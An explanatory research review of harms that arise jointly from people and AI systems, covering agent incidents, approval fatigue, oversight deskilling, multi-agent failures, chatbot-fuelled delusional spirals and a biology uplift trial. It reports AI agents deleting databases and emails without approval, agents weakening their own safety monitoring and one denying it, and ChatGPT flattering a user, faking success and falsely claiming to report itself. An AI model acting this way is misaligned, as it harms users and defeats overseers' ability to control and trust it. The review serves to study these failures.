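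Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave too much access. It says the event affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, prompted no customer inquiries, and could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also denies that a second AWS outage took place. Hart (2026), in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, reconciles the two accounts by explaining that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes but had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. The misconfigured access explains how Kiro could delete the environment but not why it did, since an engineer with the same access would still have had to decide to delete it.

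In March 2026 Amazon rejected reports that AI-written code had caused outages on its shopping site. Amazon says one incident involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company considers the cause unrelated to AI because its systems had let one team's error spread too far. Yet acting on an AI's wrong advice is the simplest way for a person and an AI to cause harm together by mistake, although the engineer might have been misled by reading the same wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that somebody deleted the reference before a meeting to discuss the incidents.

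The evidence for the email case comes mostly from posts by the user, Summer Yue, who directs work at Meta on making AI systems do what people intend. She had connected her inbox to OpenClaw, an AI agent running on her computer, and told it to suggest what to delete but wait for her approval before acting. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent had performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. In her real inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails. Yue's messages from her phone did not stop it, and she had to run to the computer and shut down the processes.

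Yue thought her real inbox was too large. When a long session exceeds what a model can take in at once, the software compresses the earlier part, and her instruction was apparently lost as a result, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. This explanation is plausible because OpenAI found that its own models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them to remember helped. If it is right, Yue's weeks of success on a small inbox were weak evidence of how the agent would handle the large one.

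### How reasonable steps add up to damage

Huang sees a common pattern in these incidents. People authorise a task in ordinary language, but the software's permissions apply to single operations, such as running a command, and the harm appears in the outcome of the whole sequence. A record of approvals could therefore show "forty-seven green lights" without showing the combined result of the approved operations.

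Suppose an engineer asks an agent to cut the cost of storing files. The agent asks to move old files to a cheaper archive, and the engineer agrees. It then asks to delete archived files after 30 days, which seems safe because the company keeps backups. A day later it asks to stop backing up the archive, which seems safe because the archive holds only old files. The engineer approves both requests, and a month later the files are gone. Each approval was reasonable by itself, but the engineer would have rejected all three requests if the agent had presented them as one plan to destroy the files.

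The reported incidents fit this pattern less neatly than Huang suggests. In each, the damage came largely from deletion, and Lemkin and Yue had told their agents not to act without approval. A limit on deletion alone would have prevented most of the damage. Replit now keeps development work away from live databases, Amazon requires a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems, and Yue could have given her agent an account that could read emails but not delete them. Such limits hold even if the model loses or misreads an instruction, because other software enforces them.

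Limits on single operations would not have saved the files in the storage example, since an agent that manages storage must be able to move and delete files. For such cases, Huang proposes agreeing on the outcome first. He cites a Google DeepMind framework under which nobody should assign a task unless software can check the result. That rule would work for "cut the bill and keep every file recoverable", but it would be much harder to apply to an inbox, because only Yue knew which emails mattered.

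Vague instructions also leave the agent to decide how much the user has allowed. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring during coding tasks. According to the Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, the company said both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. The people who gave those instructions did not know they were approving this. One agent later denied weakening the safeguards. OpenAI said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. It suggested that the behaviour might be what it calls "benign" over-persistence, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

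### Why people stop checking

AI agents often ask for approval, and nearly all of their requests are harmless. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, its user will see about one dangerous request in a five-day working week, among 999 safe ones. The agent has to wait while the user reads each request. As a result, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem Anthropic's engineers call approval fatigue.

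Users can also learn little from some requests even when they read them, because the same command can be harmless on a test copy and disastrous on a live database. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers took shortcuts by treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do and assuming code was correct if it passed its tests.

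The best figures on approval come from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. A perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But many users have stopped reviewing altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

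Anthropic tested whether people working with an AI agent notice a dangerous command. An outside firm had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one of the agent's requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

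Adding human review to the automated check would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. The commands that the check missed were therefore harder for people too, as in the laboratory, where the AI missed the more obscure hazards.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, and someone protecting a live database would probably review requests more carefully. The decline within a session is more convincing than the 13.6%, because the stakes were low throughout, although testers who had seen many requests may have differed in other ways from those who had seen few.

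People seem to examine larger decisions more closely. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of single requests. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but a plan lets the user see where the steps lead. In the storage example, the engineer could have caught the mistake at the plan stage.

An Anthropic study from February 2026 gives a more mixed picture of experienced users. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, that share rises above 40% by about 750 sessions, but users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, up from 5%. They seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Anthropic cautions, in a passage reprinted by The Greek Courier (2026), that some may only have changed a setting they disliked. Users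 also can't step in while they are asleep, and a customer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes leaving an agent to work from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.

### Do supervisors lose their skills?

Fatigue passes with rest, but people who rely on software for long enough might also become worse at the work itself. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight suspicious growths. The doctors then had the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the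 three months after.

The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 patients in every 100 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised one, and Sánchez notes that the season, a longer trend or a change in the kind of patient could also explain the result. Three months is a short time to lose a skill the doctors had practised for nearly 28 years on average. They may have kept their skill but looked less carefully on days without the software, which would be bad for patients but easier to reverse. The average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

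A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used detection software (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
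|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors only while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither they nor the more experienced doctors did significantly better or worse after the software was gone than before it arrived.

The two studies do not directly contradict each other. The Norwegian measure left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it could not detect doctors becoming less careful about the smallest ones. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using the software, while the Polish doctors were still using it some of the time and might have come to expect its help. With only 13 and 19 doctors in the studies, chance differences between individuals also matter. Lasting loss of skill is therefore a reasonable worry, but it has not been established,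 even in colonoscopy. Neither study involved an AI agent that acts by itself.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue their own goal and judge each step as an expert would, while keeping track of a plan that changes faster than they can read, so they fall back on shortcuts. Because the agent does the work, they also get less practice at spotting its mistakes, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators.

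Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents partly on whether users approve of what they do. A tired user is more likely to approve a confident plan that is easy to skim. If developers count that approval as success, training will favour such plans, and the next tired user will find it even harder to spot their flaws. Critch and Russell's example of an email assistant involves a similar mechanism. The loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues do not measure it in any agent.

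The evidence for the rest of their argument is uneven. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that attention fades within a session. The claim that supervisors lose lasting skills depends on research like the Polish study and on developers' accounts of their own experience, but the Norwegian results count against it.

The proposed remedies involve both the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them. Developers could have users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, which prevents anchoring. They could also group related actions for users to review together, and ask for input only on decisions that need human judgement. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff, have them regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding sheer output. They could also plant known errors in the agent's work and give supervisors who miss them a rest or more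 training.

Some of these remedies have drawbacks. Measuring how long employees take to approve something is a form of surveillance, and managers might use the results to judge performance. Friction also annoys people, and there is early evidence that users may prefer systems that encourage them to rely too much on the AI.

Better agents can need less supervision because they attempt fewer dangerous actions. Suppose an agent tries something dangerous once in 1,000 actions and its supervisor catches half of these attempts, so that 5 in every 10,000 actions do damage. A better agent tries something dangerous once in 10,000 actions, but its supervisor has grown careless and catches only 5% of the attempts. About 1 action in 10,000 now does damage, so each action is about five times safer even though oversight has almost disappeared. But if people respond by giving the agent ten times as many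 actions to perform, the total damage nearly doubles. The damage can also increase if they give the agent access to things that matter much more.

Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated agents reliable enough to work without oversight, which many rules still require. They also doubt that a perfect agent is possible, because users want different and sometimes conflicting things. Their answer is weaker against the more modest proposal of letting software handle routine approvals and leaving people only the few that matter. Auto mode does this, and it caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Those users will have had little recent practice at reviewing, so exercises without AI make most sense for them.

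### When every user has an agent

So far, each agent has answered to one user or one team. Colleagues who share a budget or a calendar may soon each have their own agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated this with five AI models in 77 scenarios. In each scenario, it compared one agent that served every user with a team of agents, one per user, that could message each other. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings.

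| Setting | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing an overnight budget for AI use | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing a queue before a release | Value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Urgent patients seeking places in a full clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

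In the remaining setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

Many of the researchers' agents did nothing in large teams. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. Agents based on some other companies' models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent several times per run. Those runs usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without such interference, so a high total score can hide the fact that one user's agent cancelled another user's work.

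The personal assistants mostly failed because of timing. In at least 94% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed it. But in only 47% to 67% of those runs, depending on the model, had the message reached that agent's working text by the time it committed. When the researchers reran failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Claude Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% in reruns without any change.

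Separate agents do not always do worse. In the clinic, clearer instructions about urgent patients raised the Opus 5 teams' success from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent without those instructions. But the researchers could read every agent's record to work out what had gone wrong, and ordinary users usually cannot. The experiment also had no human supervisors, so it did not test whether users would have caught the failures. A user who approves only their own agent's requests would struggle to catch them, because a dinner booking for eight o'clock looks fine to someone who doesn't know that another guest has to eat at six.

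## Long conversations in which a person and a chatbot reinforce a false belief

When a chatbot only talks, its mistakes leave no trace outside the conversation, unlike those of an AI agent, which usually have visible results such as an empty database or a dinner booked for the wrong hour. A user may therefore have little to check an answer against except the chatbot's other answers. Since 2025, journalists, psychiatrists and courts have dealt with people who came to believe extraordinary things over weeks of talking to a chatbot. These episodes are called "delusional spirals" or "AI psychosis". *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use LLMs, points out that "AI psychosis" is not an established diagnosis. Some of the people concerned may never have been psychotic.

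### Three weeks with ChatGPT

On 6 May 2025 Allan Brooks watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, then asked ChatGPT about it. Brooks was a 47-year-old recruiter who lived outside Toronto and had no history of mental illness. He had used the chatbot for years for recipes, work emails and advice during his divorce. The New York Times later analysed his transcript in an article that DT Next published as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

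Brooks remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, sees this as the point where the replies turned from plain and accurate to flattering. Brooks then suggested that numbers might change over time. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that by the 36th message, ChatGPT was comparing him to the most advanced thinkers in physics. Around midnight he asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT answered that he was "not even remotely crazy". When he objected that he had never finished high school, it brought up Leonardo da Vinci.

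From then on, ChatGPT kept giving Brooks things to do and built its next answers on what he did. It named his theory "chronoarithmics", guided him through running code that he could not understand, and tried to use the theory to break encryption. When the real programs made little progress, it reported success anyway. Brooks believed this put banks and governments in danger, so on 15 May he wrote to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police, using documents that ChatGPT had drafted.

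Almost nobody replied. ChatGPT told Brooks that the silence showed how serious the findings were and that a security agency was probably watching him. He began looking through his curtains before he went out. He was spending more than ten hours a day in the conversation and barely eating. When his brother told him to snap out of it, ChatGPT gave him reasons to discount his brother's opinion.

Brooks had doubts throughout. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and once asked whether the theory existed only inside the conversation, which it did. ChatGPT reassured him each time. His checks failed because they kept going back to the same source, and the reviews before the Minab strike failed for much the same reason.

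Brooks also consulted Gemini, Google's chatbot. Milton reports that his first questions were leading, and Gemini replied that if the theory worked, he would be a genius almost without precedent. On 24 May he opened a new chat and asked neutrally how likely it was that such a discovery was wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at close to zero. Brooks spent the next half hour passing each chatbot's messages to the other, until ChatGPT wrote that none of it was true. By then he had written about 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million.

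Without ChatGPT, the remark about dimensions would probably have stayed a remark. Brooks supplied the idea and the persistence, while ChatGPT supplied text that looked like mathematics, tests that seemed to succeed and an explanation for every setback. (His friends contributed as well. He sent them screenshots, and they were enthusiastic.)

Clinicians disagree about Brooks's condition. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. The therapist who treated him afterwards did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. If Vasan is right, Brooks was more vulnerable than he seemed, but ChatGPT still contributed to the harm because, in her view, it made a small problem much worse.

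### How agreement comes to look like evidence

The loop has four steps:

1. The user states an idea.
2. The model supports it.
3. The support becomes part of the conversation, which the model processes again before it writes each new reply.
4. The user, now more confident, states a stronger version, and the model builds on that version and on its own earlier praise.

The second step depends on sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy comes partly from training models on people's ratings, because people tend to give high scores to replies that agree with them.

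A chatbot's support is evidence for an idea only if the chatbot would have been less likely to support the idea if it were false. Suppose an honest adviser supports 80% of true ideas and 40% of false ones. Support from this adviser is twice as likely for a true idea, so it should double the odds that the idea is true. A user who gives an idea a 10% chance of being true starts at odds of 1 to 9. Five doublings raise the odds to 32 to 9, a probability of about 78%.

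Suppose 70% of the chatbot's replies are automatic agreement and 30% come from the honest adviser. The chatbot then supports true ideas 94% of the time and false ones 82% of the time, so each supportive reply should raise the odds that an idea is true by only about 15%.

| Supportive replies | Belief if the user takes them at face value | Belief if the user allows for 70% automatic agreement |
|---|---|---|
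| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 11% |
| 2 | 31% | 13% |
| 3 | 47% | 14% |
| 4 | 64% | 16% |
| 5 | 78% | 18% |

If the chatbot agreed with everything, the user should stay at 10% no matter how many replies arrived. Criticism from a flattering chatbot, however, is strong evidence. In the 70% case, one critical reply should cut the odds to a third of their previous value, which cancels about eight supportive replies. Real users cannot make this calculation because nobody tells them how often their chatbot would have agreed anyway.

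### Even an ideal reasoner can spiral

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a simulated user who updates her beliefs perfectly by the rules of probability can spiral into a false belief. She is trying to find out which of two claims is true, such as that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous, and starts out giving each a 50% chance.

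In each round the user states an opinion, usually the one they currently think more likely. The chatbot draws two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. It then replies either impartially, by reporting one of the facts at random, or sycophantically, by reporting whatever best supports the user's opinion and making something up if necessary. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

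This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened in half of the conversations when every reply was sycophantic, and making even 10% of replies sycophantic raised the rate significantly. A chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, did less damage, so agreeing with the user added to the harm done by the falsehoods.

This user is rational but assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies, which helped but did not solve the problem.

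One remedy was to make the chatbot truthful, so that it could choose which fact to report but could not invent any. Suppose it has two facts to choose from, each with a 40% chance of supporting the false opinion. A user who states that opinion then hears a true fact in its favour 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), compared with 40% from an impartial chatbot. If the chatbot selects every reply this way, once the user's confidence in the truth falls below about 29%, she hears more facts against it than for it, and each of these makes her more likely to state the false opinion again.

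The other remedy was to warn the user, who then estimated during the conversation how sycophantic the chatbot was. When between 10% and 50% of the replies were sycophantic, she still spiralled into a false belief more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery became obvious and she learned to ignore it. Sycophantic chatbots that told the truth misled warned users more often than those that lied, probably because selected facts are harder to recognise as flattery.

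Real models may be well within the harmful range. Researchers often measure sycophancy by asking a model a question, disagreeing with its answer and counting how often it changes that answer. Chandra and colleagues cite rates of 50% to 70% for several leading models. These tests measure something slightly different from the sycophancy in their simulation, so the comparison is rough.

The paper describes the ideal user in its simulation as an upper limit on how well people can resist false beliefs. That claim is too strong, because the simulated user can learn about the world only from the chatbot. Brooks reasoned less than perfectly and still escaped his false belief by asking elsewhere. The simulation does explain why his suspicions were not enough while he stayed in the conversation, and why the warning at the bottom of the screen that ChatGPT can make mistakes had so little effect.

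### Experiments on bias and flattery

Researchers can't ethically induce delusions in volunteers, so experiments use milder errors. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, ran a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people saw each group of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average face was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

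The researchers trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it chose "more sad" 65% of the time. The human answers were noisy, and a program that cannot find a reliable pattern in them can improve its score by favouring the more common answer. In an extreme test with random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", the program learned to give that answer for every group.

New participants then judged each group, saw the program's answer and could change their own. In their initial answers, given before they saw the program's, they chose "more sad" 51% of the time in the first block of trials and 61% in the last. This increase did not occur when people saw other people's answers instead, and it was smaller when participants believed that the program's answers came from a person. An accurate program improved people's judgement, so the loop magnifies a bias only if there is one to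 begin with.

The experiment demonstrates that influence can pass from people to an AI and from the AI to people, but not that this happens within a conversation. The program learned from one group and influenced another, and it did not adapt to anyone while they were using it. Judging whether a face looks sad is also very different from holding a belief about one's place in history.

Experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, found that sycophantic replies made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict with someone else, according to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*. The replies also made people trust the AI more and more inclined to use it again. A company that judges its chatbot by user satisfaction would therefore rate the harmful version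 highly.

### What real chat logs contain

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) calls this loop "bidirectional belief amplification", now its best-known name. The paper compares it to *folie à deux*, in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that the classic condition starts with one person who is truly psychotic, which a chatbot cannot be. Dohnány and colleagues had said that they use words like "belief" for chatbots only as shorthand. Despite the objection, the comparison can still describe the conversation, but it does not show what illness the user has, if any.

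The alternative is that the user develops the false belief without the chatbot contributing to it. People have had delusions about radio, television and X-rays, none of which could reply to them, and chatbots might merely be the latest technology to feature in delusions.

Two papers from 2026 studied such conversations using chat logs donated by 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of them from a support group called the Human Line Project. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to label 391,562 messages for 28 features, such as praise or claims to be conscious. The LLM's labels matched the researchers' judgement 78% of the time on a sample.

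More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way. In 37.5% they described the user or the user's ideas as hugely important, and in 21% they claimed or implied that they were conscious. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. Conversations continued more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side, though this may be because people who are already absorbed send more such messages.

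Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed users to help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used almost the same logs to study who influenced whom. Their statistical model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion, based on all the earlier messages that did. Each earlier endorsement makes another more likely, but this effect fades over time. The model fitted the logs far better when it allowed the chatbot to influence the user than when it did not.

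The table gives each push on a logarithmic scale, where adding 0.7 doubles the odds that a message endorses a delusion and adding 1.1 triples them. It gives half-lives in number of messages sent by the affected speaker.

| Influence | Strength of one message | Half-life in messages | Average push across the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
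| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users pushed hard but briefly, and the chatbots then kept the delusion going, mainly by staying consistent with what they had already written. This fault differs from sycophancy because a chatbot that stopped flattering users could still continue a delusion that its earlier messages supported.

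The Times gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts from the middle of Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT and had them write the next reply. Both replied much as ChatGPT had, although a new Gemini chat had dismissed the theory when Brooks described it neutrally. The earlier text seems to have affected the replies more than the choice of model did. If so, a memory feature that brings old chats into new ones, as ChatGPT's had begun to do that year, removes some of the benefit of starting a new chat.

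The logs are not proof that the chatbots changed anyone's mind. If a user's mania was worsening for some other reason, both sides' messages might become more delusional as if one were influencing the other. The labels are also rough, since human raters disagreed with the LLM on about a third of the user messages it had marked as delusional. Everyone in the sample had already come to harm, so it contains no conversations in which a chatbot talked someone out of a strange idea.

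### How many people, and would they have become ill anyway?

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users, according to the Pulitzer Center, which also quotes OpenAI's caution that the estimates may change significantly. The estimate includes everyone who shows these signs while using ChatGPT, whatever the cause, and many of them would have been ill that week without it.

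Case reports are also weak evidence that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases by the time Chandra and colleagues wrote, and reports link serious ones to at least 14 deaths. But about 3% of people have a psychotic episode at some point, according to *AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025), a web page from If Anyone Builds It that warns about AI. At that rate, about 24 million ChatGPT users will have one in their lives, so a few hundred episodes involving a chatbot would prove little. The page also makes the fair point that the cases still show how the model treats vulnerable people, but they don't show how many of those people it made worse.

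*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) notes that many of the reported cases involve people with existing mental health conditions. Someone in the early stages of an illness may sleep less, withdraw from friends and turn to a chatbot at night, so the illness may be causing the heavy use. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that vulnerability and heavy use combine with sycophancy and false information. This fits the idea of joint harm well, but it has not been established.

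The best clinical count comes from a medical centre in Tennessee. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients (0.013%) with a psychotic disorder whose use of a chatbot had made their symptoms worse. A case appears in the records only if staff learned of the chatbot use and wrote it down, so the true number is probably higher.

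The researchers judged that the chatbot amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3. Yet 17 of the 28 people were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients whose chatbot use was harmless. On this evidence, people who are just becoming ill are most at risk, at a stage when a sceptical answer might help and other people may not have noticed the illness.

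Bergson and colleagues' figure is not comparable to OpenAI's 0.07%, although they say the two converge. Theirs is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's is a share of all users in a week. To find out how much illness chatbots add, researchers would need to follow similar people who do and do not use them heavily. The claim that chatbots worsen some people's delusions is well supported, but until someone does such a study, any estimate of how many people this affects is close to a guess.

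### What companies have changed

OpenAI already had tools that could have flagged the Brooks conversation. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, ran OpenAI's own automatic text-labelling programs, called classifiers, on more than 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Milton reports that they marked 86% as unwavering agreement and 91% as flattery about how special he was. In Nolan (2025), *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, Adler says that these signals were not connected to the rest of the safety system. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report itself, it falsely claimed to have done so. Brooks also contacted OpenAI's support staff himself, and they offered advice on personalisation settings.

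Most of the evidence on spirals concerns GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025. In April 2025, the week before Brooks asked about pi, OpenAI withdrew an especially flattering update to the model. That August, the company released GPT-5, designed to flatter less, and added reminders to take breaks. It later said that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unsuitable replies to distressed users by 65% to 80%. Adler has warned, in a post quoted by Santa Clara University, that companies tend to publish the findings that make them look good.

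There is some outside evidence of improvement, but not much. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations and the later GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge a delusion. Moore and colleagues still found sycophancy and delusions in the GPT-5 conversations among their logs, though they had too few to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025, alleging that it had rushed GPT-4o to market after inadequate tests. OpenAI called his experience heartbreaking and had not filed a defence by March 2026.

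Each reply in a conversation builds on the ones before it, so a modest improvement in a chatbot's honesty may end fewer spirals early than it would if replies were independent. With independent replies, a chatbot that answered honestly only one time in ten when a user asked whether an idea was real would have about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of giving reassurance all 50 times it was asked. Because replies are not independent, Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after it has already endorsed a delusion. A model that passes only the usual tests, which begin with a new user and no earlier messages, might still have given Brooks the same answer the fiftieth time he asked as it did the first time.

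## Beginners in a biology laboratory with and without AI

Brooks was harmed because he believed ChatGPT's wrong answers. But when a user wants to do damage, wrong answers will probably make the plan fail. In this capability route to joint harm, the AI supplies a skill that its user lacks. Governments and AI companies worry, for example, that a beginner could use an LLM to learn how to make a dangerous virus.

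Uplift, the gain over the resources people already had, depends on both the model and its user. Suppose a model can answer 80% of the questions that come up in a project, but its user asks clearly enough and recognises a good answer only half the time. The user then gets 40% of the answers. If a search engine would have supplied 35%, the uplift is 5 percentage points, even though the model would score 80% when tested alone. A better-trained user might gain far more from the same model, while an expert who already knew the answers would gain nothing. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, therefore describes uplift trials as measuring the combination of what the model can do and how well the participants can use it.

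### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial comparing beginners in a biology laboratory with and without AI. One of METR's researchers helped run it at Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and everyone took a four-hour course in using LLMs. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to work with the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to work with the internet but no AI tools, which were blocked.

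The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with a goal for each task but no instructions, and could try again as often as they liked. The tasks simulated building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a safe virus that cannot multiply by itself. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing the virus. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had made them. The models ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous questions, so the results apply to unprotected models.

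The success rates for single tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the trial.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 10% | 7% |
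| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

### Nine successes

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. The risk ratio divides one success rate by the other:

risk ratio = (4/77) / (5/76) = 0.052 / 0.066 = 0.79

Taken at face value, people with AI were about a fifth less likely to succeed. But only nine people succeeded at all, which makes the ratio very uncertain. The usual approximation measures the uncertainty on a logarithmic scale:

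standard error = √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.65

Nearly all of this comes from 1/4 and 1/5, the terms for the people who succeeded, so a trial with many participants can still be imprecise if almost all of them fail. The logarithm of 0.79 is −0.24. Going 1.96 standard errors in either direction from there gives −1.51 to 1.04, which corresponds to ratios from 0.22 to 2.83. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small counts and got a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

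At the bottom of that interval, AI would have cut the success rate from 6.6% to about 1.6%, and at the top it would have raised the rate to about 17%. The trial therefore can't rule out either a serious hindrance or a more than doubled chance of success. It also can't rule out no effect, since a ratio of 1 is well inside the interval. If just two more people with AI had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18 and the main result would have been a small benefit.

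The researchers planned the trial for completion rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer participants succeeded. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is still decent evidence against the enormous effect that many people had feared.

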